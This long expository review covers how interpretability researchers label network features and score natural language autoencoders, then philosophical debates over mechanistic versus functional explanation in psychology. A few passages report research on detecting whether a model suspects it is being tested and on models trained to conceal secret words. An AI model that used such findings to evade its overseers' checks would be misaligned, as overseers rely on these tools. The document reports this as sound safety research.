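Networks have too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use a separate language model to label them. They usually start by training a sparse autoencoder, a simpler network that rebuilds the original network's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the score doesn't depend on whether a person could understand the features.

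To label a feature, researchers collect the passages in which it was most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of scoring the label. In simulation, a language model uses only the label to predict how active the feature will be on each word of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Suppose the label is "money" and the text is "The bill was nine euros". If the actual activity on the five words is 0, 6, 0, 0 and 8, and the model predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, the correlation is about 0.98. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use tests that need less. In detection, the model uses the label to pick out the passages that contain a word on which the feature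 was active. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether those are the words on which the feature was active.

All three methods test whether a label predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does. A lamp on a car's dashboard comes on when the oil runs low, so "low oil" predicts when it is lit, but removing the bulb wouldn't affect the engine. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, therefore class machine-written labels as evidence of association, which does not confirm that a feature has any causal role. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers who introduced simulation scoring gave a similar warning. A good score doesn't show whether a label describes what a feature does or only something correlated with it, and a label of the second kind may fail on a different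 kind of text.

Heap and colleagues also found that features can get good labels in a network that has learned nothing. They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. In some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained and random versions, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a large Llama model write and score the labels. In the largest model they tested, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where a word entered the network as different random noise each time it appeared.

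Random weights can still preserve some of the structure in the text. If the same word always enters the network as the same numbers, a feature may respond to that word and little else. The label "the word *river*" would then be accurate and score well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if training had made them more abstract. In the random networks, features in later layers still mostly responded to one word or a few. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe a feature's activity briefly, which may also be true of features in a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several other methods that find plausible explanations in random networks.

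### Descriptions in whole sentences

In 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic went beyond short labels and trained a system to describe activations in several sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations from a single layer at a single position in a text and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor gets close. The usual score is:

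```
fraction of variance explained = 1 − (E / E₀)
```

*E* is the average squared error of the rebuilt activations, and *E*₀ is the error from guessing the average activation every time. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The systems for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. "Explained" has only its statistical meaning here, so a description can score well without being true or even readable. To get readable English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and then penalise the verbaliser for departing too far from that style.

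Šekrst and Geld argue that this score rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, whether or not they explain it. They imagine a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" might be enough for the reconstructor, so the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. Similarly, a friend sent to "the tall dentist by the window" at a party can still find the right person if that person is actually a plumber.

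*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that two systems can score almost equally even when one makes far fewer true claims. The experimenters trained one system on Claude's ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had made as false as it could. Both described the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model. After training, the system that started from false summaries scored 0.68 and the ordinary one 0.70. A later Claude model checked the descriptions against the texts and judged only 0.7 per cent of the claims to be true for the system that started from false summaries, and 7.6 per cent for the ordinary one. One likely reason the scores were so close is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, scored 0.67.

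Anthropic's larger system was more accurate. About 64 per cent of its claims about a text's theme were true, but only 24 per cent of its claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The score is therefore somewhat related to truth, but they consider it too noisy for checking individual claims. They tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as evidence that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

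Better checks come from outside the training cycle. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the activations at the end of that line suggested a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to Claude's own activations. When they added it strongly enough, Claude ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though the method worked only about half the time.

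The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push might have just made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even number despite the user asking for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the situation. Šekrst and Geld agree that the state affects the answer, but argue that it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. If we apply McDermott's test and give the state a meaningless name, the claim that it affects the answer would still hold, but calling it a belief would need separate evidence.

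The same difficulty arises in one of the main uses of these systems, finding out whether a model suspects that researchers are testing it. Nobody can observe that suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic and found that descriptions mentioning a test became less common or stayed about as rare. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registered how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way.

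A common worry is that the verbaliser only guesses at the surrounding text and reads nothing else from the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on copies of a model that had learned to conceal different secret words, which the researchers knew in advance. Three copies received exactly the same text, but the verbaliser gave three different answers, so it must have drawn on something besides the text.

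Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, a writer's native language and the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Longer training made the descriptions worse at revealing a book's period and the technique behind a mathematical answer, even while the reconstructions kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but using such rewards for longer made them vague.

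A description that explains a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain a short program with a function for choosing random numbers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, which is the mistake McDermott warned programmers about.

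Karvonen and colleagues then asked a stronger model to predict the effects of such edits. It did no better with labelled features or sentence-long descriptions of the activations than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Similar tools have helped investigators uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so the failure may not extend to every use. The test also did not allow ablation or other interventions on the network, which might have revealed the causes missing from the descriptions.

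## Why mechanists call functional analyses incomplete

Clear labels alone would not satisfy Craver. Every box in a diagram could name an operation simple enough for a machine, and Craver would still want to know which part of the system carries it out. This objection applies most directly to analyses like Cummins's account of multiplying on paper, in which all the simpler abilities belong to the whole person. Weiskopf, who disagrees with Craver, sets out the reasoning in numbered steps:

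1. Functional analyses of this kind name no components.
2. An explanation that names no components only redescribes the phenomenon or gives a how-possibly model.
3. Redescriptions and how-possibly models do not explain.
4. So functional analyses of this kind do not explain.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks these analyses can explain must reject a premise. By definition, Premise 1 is true of analyses that mention only abilities of the whole system, but it is false of many box-and-arrow diagrams. Broadbent's filter and Atkinson and Shiffrin's stores, for example, were meant as parts of a person, even if nobody knew where to find them.

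Philosophers who think that a merely possible mechanism can explain something reject premise 3. Weiskopf accepts most of it, but makes an exception for questions about how physically different systems can share an ability. A range of how-possibly models may be enough to answer such a question.

Weiskopf mainly disputes premise 2, which assumes that without components nobody could tell a correct analysis from one that merely gives the right outputs. Weiskopf replies that researchers can also collect evidence about abilities. Suppose they analyse a child's ability to do division as a combination of the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. They can test each ability separately, and may discover that the child divides in some other way. Such tests reveal more than the child's final answers do, though a child who can multiply and add might not use those abilities when dividing.

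Craver also objects that functional analysis does not lead to a unique explanation. Cummins wrote in 1983 that different ways of interpreting a system's steps as a program for the same task do not compete, which sounds like an admission that any of them is acceptable. Weiskopf thinks this reading misunderstands Cummins, who was discussing what a system's states mean, such as whether the opening and closing of some gates counts as adding numbers. Cummins also held that a grammar can predict everything a speaker accepts and still explain nothing if the speaker does not embody it.

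### Functional analyses as mechanism sketches

In 2011 Craver and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a more conciliatory view. A summary posted before their paper came out, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, describes functional analyses as mechanistic explanations with some of the structure left out. Filling in that structure turns the analysis into a full mechanistic explanation. On this view, psychologists and neuroscientists are therefore describing the same mechanisms.

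This view in effect gives up premise 1, because it treats every genuine functional analysis as about components, whether or not it names them. It also weakens the conclusion from "does not explain" to "explains incompletely". But Piccinini and Craver still hold that an analysis does not explain if it makes no commitment about components. They write that the analysis of a task is either "an elliptical form of mechanistic explanation or it is no explanation at all" (quoted in Bantegnie 2022, *Psychology and Neuroscience*).

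Piccinini and Craver make this case separately for three kinds of functional analysis. Task analysis mentions only abilities of the whole system, as in Cummins's example of the cook. They worry that people can divide an ability in countless ways. For example, one could divide multiplying 27 by 32 into what a person does in the first ten seconds and what they do afterwards. These two slices add up to the whole but explain nothing. Piccinini and Craver argue that a simpler ability is just an arbitrary slice unless it belongs to specific components or configurations of components, which a task analysis does not identify. They accept that the parts responsible for an ability may be widely scattered, so they do not require one brain region per ability.

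Cummins's own standards rule out the ten-second slices, which are neither simpler than multiplying nor different in kind from it. But those standards do not give a way to choose between two sensible divisions of the same ability, such as column addition and the two-route method. Piccinini and Craver are right that choosing between them requires something else.

Analysis by internal states explains what a system does by the states it passes through. For example, two rules can describe a machine that sells drinks for two euros and takes only one-euro coins. In state A, a coin moves it to state B. In state B, a coin makes it release a drink and return to state A. Another machine might count every coin it has ever received and release a drink whenever the total is even. Either machine's rules predict everything a customer will see, but the first machine might contain a switch with two positions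 and the second a counter with many. Piccinini and Craver hold that internal states must be states of a system's components, so the two rules are incomplete until they specify which components are in state A or B. Without that information, they argue, nobody can distinguish an explanation from a model that merely predicts correctly.

Bantegnie thinks this kind of analysis does not explain abilities at all. The drinks machine can sell drinks whatever state it is in, and a changing state cannot by itself explain a constant ability. On Bantegnie's view, internal states explain particular actions. For example, a woman waves because she wants to greet a friend and believes the friend will see her.

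Boxology, the third kind, names components but identifies them only by what they do. A diagram of how people recognise faces might have a box that stores the faces they have seen before, but it leaves out the structure of whatever does the storing, such as its location, shape and connections to other parts. A mechanistic explanation would include both the job and the structure. For instance, it might place the storage in part of the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Premise 1 is not true of boxology, so here Piccinini and Craver object only that it describes the parts in too little detail.

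### How operations and parts limit each other

Piccinini and Craver also argue that psychologists cannot settle the operations first and leave the parts for later, because each limits what the other can be. For example, if a box holds a digit until another box uses it, the part that does this must have at least ten distinguishable states and stay in one until something changes it. A wheel with ten notches could do this, but not a spring that always returns to the same position.

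A system's parts also limit which operations it can perform. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a nerve cell takes a few milliseconds to respond, whereas people can recognise an object in about half a second. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, only about 100 steps can happen in sequence in that time, though many more can happen in parallel. A model that needs 1,000 comparisons in a row to recognise an object must therefore be wrong about people, even if it always identifies the object correctly.

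Barberis (2013) notes in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs* that Piccinini and Craver let psychologists choose which phenomena to study, which experiments to run and which concepts to use. But on their view, psychologists may not treat facts about the brain as irrelevant to whether their explanations are correct.

However, an explanation that mentions operations does not necessarily have to mention parts. In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) observes that critics accept that operations and parts depend on each other, but deny that this makes it impossible to describe them separately. Rumana thinks whether an explanation needs to mention parts depends on what someone wants explained. Suppose a person adds 36 and 59 and gets 85. If the question is why the answer was 85 and not 95, "the person forgot to carry" answers it without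 naming any part. If the question is about everything that made a difference to the person writing 85 on that occasion, the parts matter as much as the operations. Rumana concludes that the mechanists' argument works only for the second kind of question. It also fails for general questions about a type of behaviour, because different parts may carry out the same operations in different individuals.

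These restrictions are a large concession, because psychologists mostly want to explain abilities that many people share, or why people respond one way rather than another. They rarely try to explain everything about a single response.

Rumana then argues that even an explanation of a single response may include something besides the mechanism. The correct answer to 36 + 59 is 95 whatever happens in anyone's head. To explain how someone gets the answer right, an analysis has to relate the person's steps to a standard of correctness, which Rumana thinks comes from the task rather than from the person's parts. If so, a functional analysis is more than a mechanistic explanation with gaps. Some philosophers would reply that what counts as correct depends on what the mechanism does or what it evolved to do. Rumana does not try to refute them, and claims only that the dispute over functional analysis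 may depend on this dispute about tasks.

### What psychologists do and what they should do

Bantegnie argues that Piccinini and Craver's reasons do not match their conclusion. They conclude that functional analyses already are mechanism sketches, but their reasons concern what psychologists should do. Two models of different mechanisms can predict the same behaviour, so psychologists who want to explain it should find out which mechanism is present. Similarly, the fact that cups vary in size may be a good reason for recipes to give weights in grams, but it does not make a recipe in cups an unfinished recipe in grams.

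Bantegnie's objection depends on a particular reading of "mechanism sketch". Because a diagram of a mental ability may not mention the brain, Bantegnie argues that it counts as a sketch of a brain mechanism only if the person who drew it meant the boxes to stand for brain structures. Whether psychologists mean this is a factual question. One piece of evidence that they do would be that they gradually replaced terms such as "short-term store" with the names of brain structures.

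Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, had already objected that the sketch proposal glosses over difficulties about how cognitive psychologists work and what their models are. Bantegnie reports that Stinson later described several cases from research on attention and memory in which psychologists had not made such replacements. These cases count against the idea that psychologists follow neuroscientists' rules for locating functions in the brain. But they do not refute the sketch thesis as Bantegnie understands it, because people can intend to refer to a brain structure without using its name.

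Bantegnie's objection succeeds against the claim that psychology and neuroscience already give the same kind of explanation, but it does not undermine Piccinini and Craver's advice. Atkinson and Shiffrin's diagram explains just as much about memory whether or not they thought of its boxes as places in the brain.

### Matching a model's variables to parts

In 2011 Craver also published, with the philosopher David Kaplan, a rule for mathematical models. It applies only to models in cognitive and systems neuroscience, which study mental abilities and networks of nerve cells. Under this rule, a model is explanatory only if its variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components.

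One of their examples is a model of finger movements that the physicist Hermann Haken and colleagues published in 1985. Most people can wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If they speed up, they reach a point where their fingers switch, against their intention, to moving inwards and outwards together. The model describes this with a single equation:

```
dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ
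```

The variable φ measures how far one finger's cycle is ahead of the other's. It is 0° when both fingers move inwards together, and 180° when one moves inwards as the other moves outwards. The left side of the equation is the rate at which φ changes. The numbers *a* and *b* are positive, and the ratio *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up.

At 180° both sines are zero, so the parallel movement continues. If a small slip reduces φ to 170°, the result depends on speed. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, for slow movement, the right side is about −0.17 + 0.68 = 0.51, which is positive, so φ rises back to 180°. With *b* = 0.2, for fast movement, it is about −0.17 + 0.14 = −0.03, so φ keeps falling until it reaches 0°. The switch out of parallel movement happens when *b*/*a* drops below one quarter. Near 0°, φ always returns to 0°, which is why people's fingers do not switch the other way.

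The model predicts the switch well, but φ describes a relation between two moving fingers, and modellers choose *a* and *b* to fit the movements. Nothing in the equation stands for a muscle, a nerve or a region of the brain. Kaplan and Craver therefore say that the model describes the phenomenon but does not explain it. Their rule turns premise 2 into a test for checking a model one variable at a time, but adds no new argument for the premise. A critic who thinks the equation explains why the switch goes only one way therefore has no reason to accept the rule.

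### How much detail is enough

If an explanation must describe parts, it seems to have no stopping point, since parts have parts of their own. Kaplan encouraged this worry in another 2011 paper by endorsing the idea that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. Taken literally, this means the best explanation of anything a person does would be a list of every molecule in the brain.

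The rule itself requires less than that. Barberis states a similar set of conditions, in which a model's variables have to represent only some of the relevant parts and activities. In *Are More Details Better?*, Craver and Kaplan (2020) reject the demand for endless detail. They argue that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast someone wants explained. If an adding machine shows 85 instead of 95, a missing tooth on the ones wheel is relevant to explaining the error, but the colour of the case isn't. The metal of the wheel matters only if someone wants to know why the tooth broke off.

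This is a good answer to the worry about molecules, but it weakens the charge that functional analyses are incomplete. In a passage that Rumana quotes, Craver and Kaplan describe phenomena such as working memory as multifaceted. Each name is shorthand for many features, and explaining the whole phenomenon means explaining all of them. By that standard, almost every explanation in neuroscience is also incomplete. A functional analysis may already include all the detail relevant to a narrower contrast, such as 85 rather than 95.

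Other mechanists argue that leaving out detail is part of mechanistic explanation. *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (Levy and Bechtel, 2013) discusses small patterns of connection among genes in bacteria. In one, protein X switches on the gene for protein Y, and both proteins are needed to switch on a third gene, Z. When a signal activates X only briefly, X stops acting before enough Y has built up, so Z stays off. A longer signal gives Y time to build up, and Z switches on. When the signal ends, X stops acting and Z switches off without delay. Z therefore does not respond to short signals, which may be accidental. The explanation works for any molecules connected in this way, and Levy and Bechtel regard it as mechanistic because it describes how parts are organised.

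In *Mechanistic Abstraction*, Boone and Piccinini (2016) argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves out some details. An explanation of a general phenomenon, such as how nerve cells fire, should describe what the many individual mechanisms have in common and omit what is peculiar to each.

But a drawing of X, Y and Z is a box-and-arrow diagram. It is still mechanistic because biologists know that the boxes stand for particular genes and proteins and the arrows for one switching on another. Mechanists are therefore demanding much less than before, since a diagram can include very little detail about the parts as long as its boxes stand for actual parts. In *Gualtiero Piccinini's Physical Computation*, a review of a book by Piccinini, Rescorla doubts that meeting even this demand helps in modelling the mind. Piccinini defines computation so that silicon chips, neurons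 or wooden levers could in principle carry out the same computation. Rescorla grants that mechanistic descriptions are valuable to people who build computers, but does not think it evident that they add anything useful to a computational model of a mind.

Barberis turns the point about generality into a dilemma for Piccinini and Craver. A model of column addition that covers both schoolchildren and adding machines cannot include pencils or wheels, so modellers must give up some precision to gain generality. If mechanists value generality, they cannot call a functional analysis unsatisfactory merely because it omits parts to achieve it. If they don't, functional analysis has a different aim from mechanistic explanation and is not just an incomplete version of it. Boone and Piccinini clearly value generality. Their position is easier to defend than the original sketch thesis, but it drops the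 assumption that filling in the parts always improves an analysis.

### True models that explain badly

A model can also describe real parts and real causal links between them, yet still explain badly. Franklin-Hall argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists have no working rule for excluding such models. The test case is how a nerve cell releases signalling molecules at one end when similar molecules reach it at the other. In the textbook explanation, the arriving molecules open channels in the membrane, and sodium enters and starts an impulse that travels to the far end. Calcium then enters the cell there, and small sacs merge with the membrane and release the molecules they contain.

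Franklin-Hall constructs three worse models of the same ability. In the first, the arriving molecules always make the membrane vibrate slightly, and this vibration predicts the entry of calcium and then the release. The predictions are correct, although the vibration has no effect on what follows. The second model divides the cell into four equal lengths. A change of state in each quarter causes a change in the next, until the fourth releases the molecules. The third model tracks every atom in the cell.

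Mechanists would exclude the vibration model because it treats a correlation as a cause. Some of them, including Craver, use a theory of causation that other philosophers developed, and Franklin-Hall complains that this part of their account is not their own contribution. That hardly matters for judging diagrams, since the theory can work as a test whoever developed it. The complaint is more serious against mechanists who define causes as activities, because they admit that they cannot say what all activities have in common and can only point to the ones that scientists recognise.

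The quarters of a cell are harder to exclude, because every statement in that model is true and each step does cause the next. Franklin-Hall finds that the quarters can pass all of Craver's tests for real parts. Several independent techniques can detect a quarter's properties, and experimenters can interfere with one quarter to affect the next. The quarters exist in healthy cells, not only under strange laboratory conditions. Craver also requires a part to have stable properties, and the only property that matters here, a quarter's tendency to pass on a change, lasts as long as the cell can signal. These tests helped show that ion channels were real, but they do not show that channels are better parts for an explanation than quarters are.

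One way to separate the two models is to compare the what-if questions they let us answer. The textbook model implies that a drug that blocks the calcium channels at the far end will stop the release, even though the impulse still arrives. The model with four quarters does not imply this. But this comparison tests a model's predictions, not whether it names parts, so an analysis that names no parts can also do well. For example, the diagram of column addition correctly implies that someone who never carries will get 36 + 59 wrong but 32 + 45 right.

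## The case for models that match no single part of the brain

Weiskopf rejects even the demand that the boxes in a psychological model stand for actual parts. He argues that some of psychology's best models explain people's abilities although their boxes match no distinct part of the brain. His main examples are three computer models, one of how people recognise objects and two of how they sort things into categories.

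### How JIM recognises a mug

JIM, short for "John and Irv's Model", is a simulated neural network that identifies objects in line drawings. John Hummel and Irving Biederman published it in 1992. Biederman had proposed that people recognise objects by dividing them into simple solid shapes he called geons, such as cylinders, cones and blocks, and registering how these fit together. A mug, for instance, is a cylinder with a small curved tube at its side. Because geons are three-dimensional, the same description fits a mug from many angles.

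JIM has seven layers:

| Layer | What its units stand for | When the drawing shows a mug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edges | The lines of the drawing |
| 2 | Points where edges meet, axes of symmetry, and filled regions | The points where the handle joins the body, and a line down the middle of the body |
| 3 | Attributes of geons, such as size, orientation and whether the axis is straight or curved | Large, vertical and straight; small and curved |
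| 4 and 5 | Relations between geons | The handle is beside the body and smaller than it |
| 6 | One geon together with its relations | A vertical cylinder beside something smaller |
| 7 | Whole objects | A mug |

Layer 3 has to keep the two geons separate. The body of the mug activates the units for "large" and "straight", and the handle activates those for "small" and "curved". If all four were active at once, the network could not distinguish a mug from a small straight cylinder attached to a large curved tube. JIM solves this problem by having the units for the body fire together at one moment and the units for the handle fire together at another. Layer 7 adds up the results over time before identifying the object.

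Hummel and Biederman gave JIM connections called fast enabling links to make the right units fire together. These are separate from the ordinary connections through which units excite or inhibit one another, and signals cross them at infinite speed. Two units can therefore fire at the same time no matter how many links lie between them. Hummel and Biederman acknowledged that the assumption of infinite speed is false and much stronger than the task requires.

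JIM also relies on its users to enter a drawing's axes of symmetry by hand, because it does not compute them. Finding these axes is difficult, and Hummel and Biederman admitted that they were assuming a solution.

Even so, JIM's performance resembles that of people. Both still recognise an object easily when its picture is moved, resized or mirrored, but do worse when the picture is rotated, for example so that the mug lies on its side.

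### How ALCOVE and SUSTAIN sort things

ALCOVE, a model John Kruschke published in 1992, sorts a new item into a category by comparing it with every example it has stored. Its first layer has a unit for each dimension on which items can differ, such as size or colour. An attention gate on each dimension determines how much differences there count. The second layer has a unit for each stored example, which becomes more active the more the new item resembles that example. These units then activate the category units in the last layer.

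A simplified version of the rule for two dimensions is:

```
distance   = (size weight × size difference) + (colour weight × colour difference)
similarity = e^(−distance)
```

Suppose a new mushroom differs by one unit in size from a stored edible mushroom, and by one unit in colour from a stored poisonous one. With a weight of 2 on size and 0.5 on colour, the distances are 2 and 0.5, so the similarities are about 0.14 and 0.61. If the chance of each answer is proportional to the similarity, the model will classify the mushroom as poisonous about four times in five. Swapping the two weights makes "edible" the more likely answer, even though the mushroom and the stored examples are the same.

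SUSTAIN, which Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2004, also uses attention gates, but it usually merges similar examples into a cluster that represents their average. It can give a single item its own cluster if that reduces mistakes. The clusters inhibit one another, so the one most like the new item wins and fills in whatever the input left out. If an animal looks like a cat, for instance, SUSTAIN can supply the name "cat" and the fact that it meows.

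### Three ways to build a model without matching parts

Unlike the analysis of how a cook bakes a cake, box-and-arrow models have components, and their arrows stand for causal influences. Weiskopf argues that they still don't describe mechanisms, because modellers use three techniques that keep a model's components from matching the brain's.

Reification means treating something as a stable object when no such object exists. Many models of thinking contain symbols that a process can store, copy and delete like words on a page, although nothing in the brain seems to be that stable. Weiskopf's other example is a model of how people understand sentences, by the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter. It has a limited supply of "activation", and comprehension gets worse as the supply runs low. No single thing in the brain corresponds to activation, because Just and Carpenter use the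 word for several resources, including chemical signalling between nerve cells, the energy supply and the state of the connections.

Functional abstraction means dividing a system into parts by what they do, even if those parts don't match its anatomy. JIM has separate networks for points where edges meet, axes of symmetry and filled regions, but the visual cortex may not have a separate map for each. Weiskopf thinks this would count against JIM only if each of its layers had to match a map in the brain. Similarly, the attention gates in ALCOVE represent the effect of attention on categorising without implying that it happens at one particular place in the brain.

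Some matches may exist, but Weiskopf expects them to be partial. In 2007 Love and Todd Gureckis proposed that the hippocampus forms SUSTAIN's new clusters, a neighbouring region detects whether an item is familiar, and the prefrontal cortex directs storage and retrieval. But each of these regions also has other functions, and the proposal gives no location for the stored clusters, which are probably spread over much of the cortex.

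Fictionalisation means adding a component to make a model run, even though the modellers know the component does not exist. Weiskopf's example is JIM's fast enabling links. Distant parts of the brain sometimes fire in step, but not through special fibres with infinite speed. Weiskopf contrasts the links with black boxes, such as the missing method for finding axes of symmetry. Someone could replace that box with a real method, but no ordinary part of a brain could do exactly what the links do.

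Weiskopf thinks these models are still explanatory because researchers can use them to answer what-if questions. A researcher can run ALCOVE with less weight on colour, or damage part of the simulation, and see how its output changes. This alone shows only what the model implies. Moving a slide rule also changes its answer, but a slide rule is a poor model of how people multiply.

The better evidence comes from experiments that shift people's attention by rewarding correct answers or disrupt it with distractions. This affects how people categorise things, how similar they judge things to be, and what they fail to notice. Weiskopf therefore argues that attention gates pass all of Craver's tests for real parts. This is a fair reply to the charge that the models merely redescribe behaviour. But the tests are not very demanding, because the arbitrary quarters of a nerve cell in Franklin-Hall's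 example also pass them.

### Looking for the models in the brain

Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, replies that all three models are mechanism sketches and that their creators meant them to be. Biederman and colleagues built JIM to model a process that might happen in human brains, and they have looked for that process there.

On Povich's account, the fast enabling links are black boxes too, because they stand in for whatever keeps nerve cells in step. They explain nothing, but they help JIM run and raise questions for neuroscientists, such as whether nerve cells can fire in step without making one another more or less active. Hummel and Biederman's remarks support Povich here. If the links are faster than the task requires, their infinite speed doesn't explain how JIM keeps geons apart. Hummel and Biederman also left open whether anyone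 would find something like the links in the brain, which suggests that they did not regard the links as pure fiction.

Povich describes a 2006 experiment in which Kenneth Hayworth and Biederman used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to test JIM's claim that people represent objects by their parts. fMRI measures changes in oxygen use that accompany nerve cell activity, and a brain region usually responds less when it represents the same thing twice in a row. Hayworth and Biederman showed people pairs of incomplete line drawings. In some pairs, the first drawing had half the lines of every part of an object and the second had the missing lines. In others, the first drawing had half the parts and the second had the rest. In a region involved in recognising objects, the response dropped for pairs that shared parts but not for pairs that shared only the object. The region therefore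 seems to represent parts rather than single lines or whole objects. This supports one stage of JIM, but it equally supports any other model with a stage for parts.

Model-based fMRI tests a model more directly. Researchers run the model on the same trials a participant completes and record the value of some internal quantity on each trial. They adjust these values for the delay between nerve activity and the oxygen signal to predict how the signal should rise and fall. Then they search the brain for places where the recorded signal follows the prediction.

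Tyler Davis, Love and Alison Preston used this method in 2012 to compare SUSTAIN with ALCOVE. Participants saw drawings of eight beetles and had to learn which lived in hole A and which in hole B, with feedback after each guess. The beetles differed in four features, and one feature predicted the correct hole for six of them. For example, three of the four beetles in hole A might have thick legs, and three of the four in hole B thin legs. The remaining two beetles were exceptions, with legs typical of the opposite hole.

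Davis and colleagues derived two quantities from each model:

| | SUSTAIN | ALCOVE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted recognition strength | Higher for the exceptions | No advantage for the exceptions |
| Predicted error | Higher for the exceptions, falling with practice | Higher for the exceptions, falling with practice |
| Did activity in the medial temporal lobe follow recognition strength? | Yes | No |
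| Did it follow error? | Yes | Yes |

The models make different predictions about recognition because ALCOVE stores every beetle separately, including those that break the rule. The medial temporal lobe, on the inner side of the brain near the ears, includes the hippocampus and neighbouring regions that help form memories. Povich concludes that SUSTAIN has better support as a description of the actual mechanism, although both models already fitted people's behaviour well.

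The experiment gives a reason to prefer SUSTAIN, but perhaps a weaker one than it appears from the table. One correlation can be statistically significant while another just misses significance, even if the difference between them could easily be due to chance. A direct comparison of how well the two predictions fit would be more convincing, but Povich does not report one.

It is also hard to infer from a correlation that a brain region corresponds to a part of the model. The signal followed recognition strength and error, not the clusters. It might have been following something that usually accompanies recognition strength, such as how surprising each beetle was. Povich counts a significant correlation as a match between model and brain in this case, but the vibration in Franklin-Hall's nerve cell also predicts the release of signalling molecules without causing it. To show that the hippocampus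 forms SUSTAIN's clusters, researchers would have to interfere with it and find the particular failure the model predicts. For example, someone who could no longer form new clusters might still learn the rule about legs but not the exceptions.

Povich is right that locating a model's operations in the brain lets us answer new what-if questions, such as how damage to the hippocampus would affect sorting. Weiskopf (2017), in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, allows any kind of evidence, including brain scans, to count for or against a psychological model, but denies that a well-supported model remains incomplete until someone has matched its boxes to the brain. The beetle experiment helps to decide which model is correct, but not whether a correct model must be matched to the brain to be complete.

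### Disputes over "part" and "sketch"

Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Weiskopf wants to reserve "part" for something with a fairly definite location, because the mechanisms that mechanists usually describe depend on where their parts are. A heart, for example, would not beat if its valves were in the wrong places. Weiskopf thinks that if a part can be a process spread over the whole cortex, the word "mechanism" excludes little. Povich answers that it still excludes collections without the right organisation, such as a heap of sand, and that scattered parts are harder to find but just as real.

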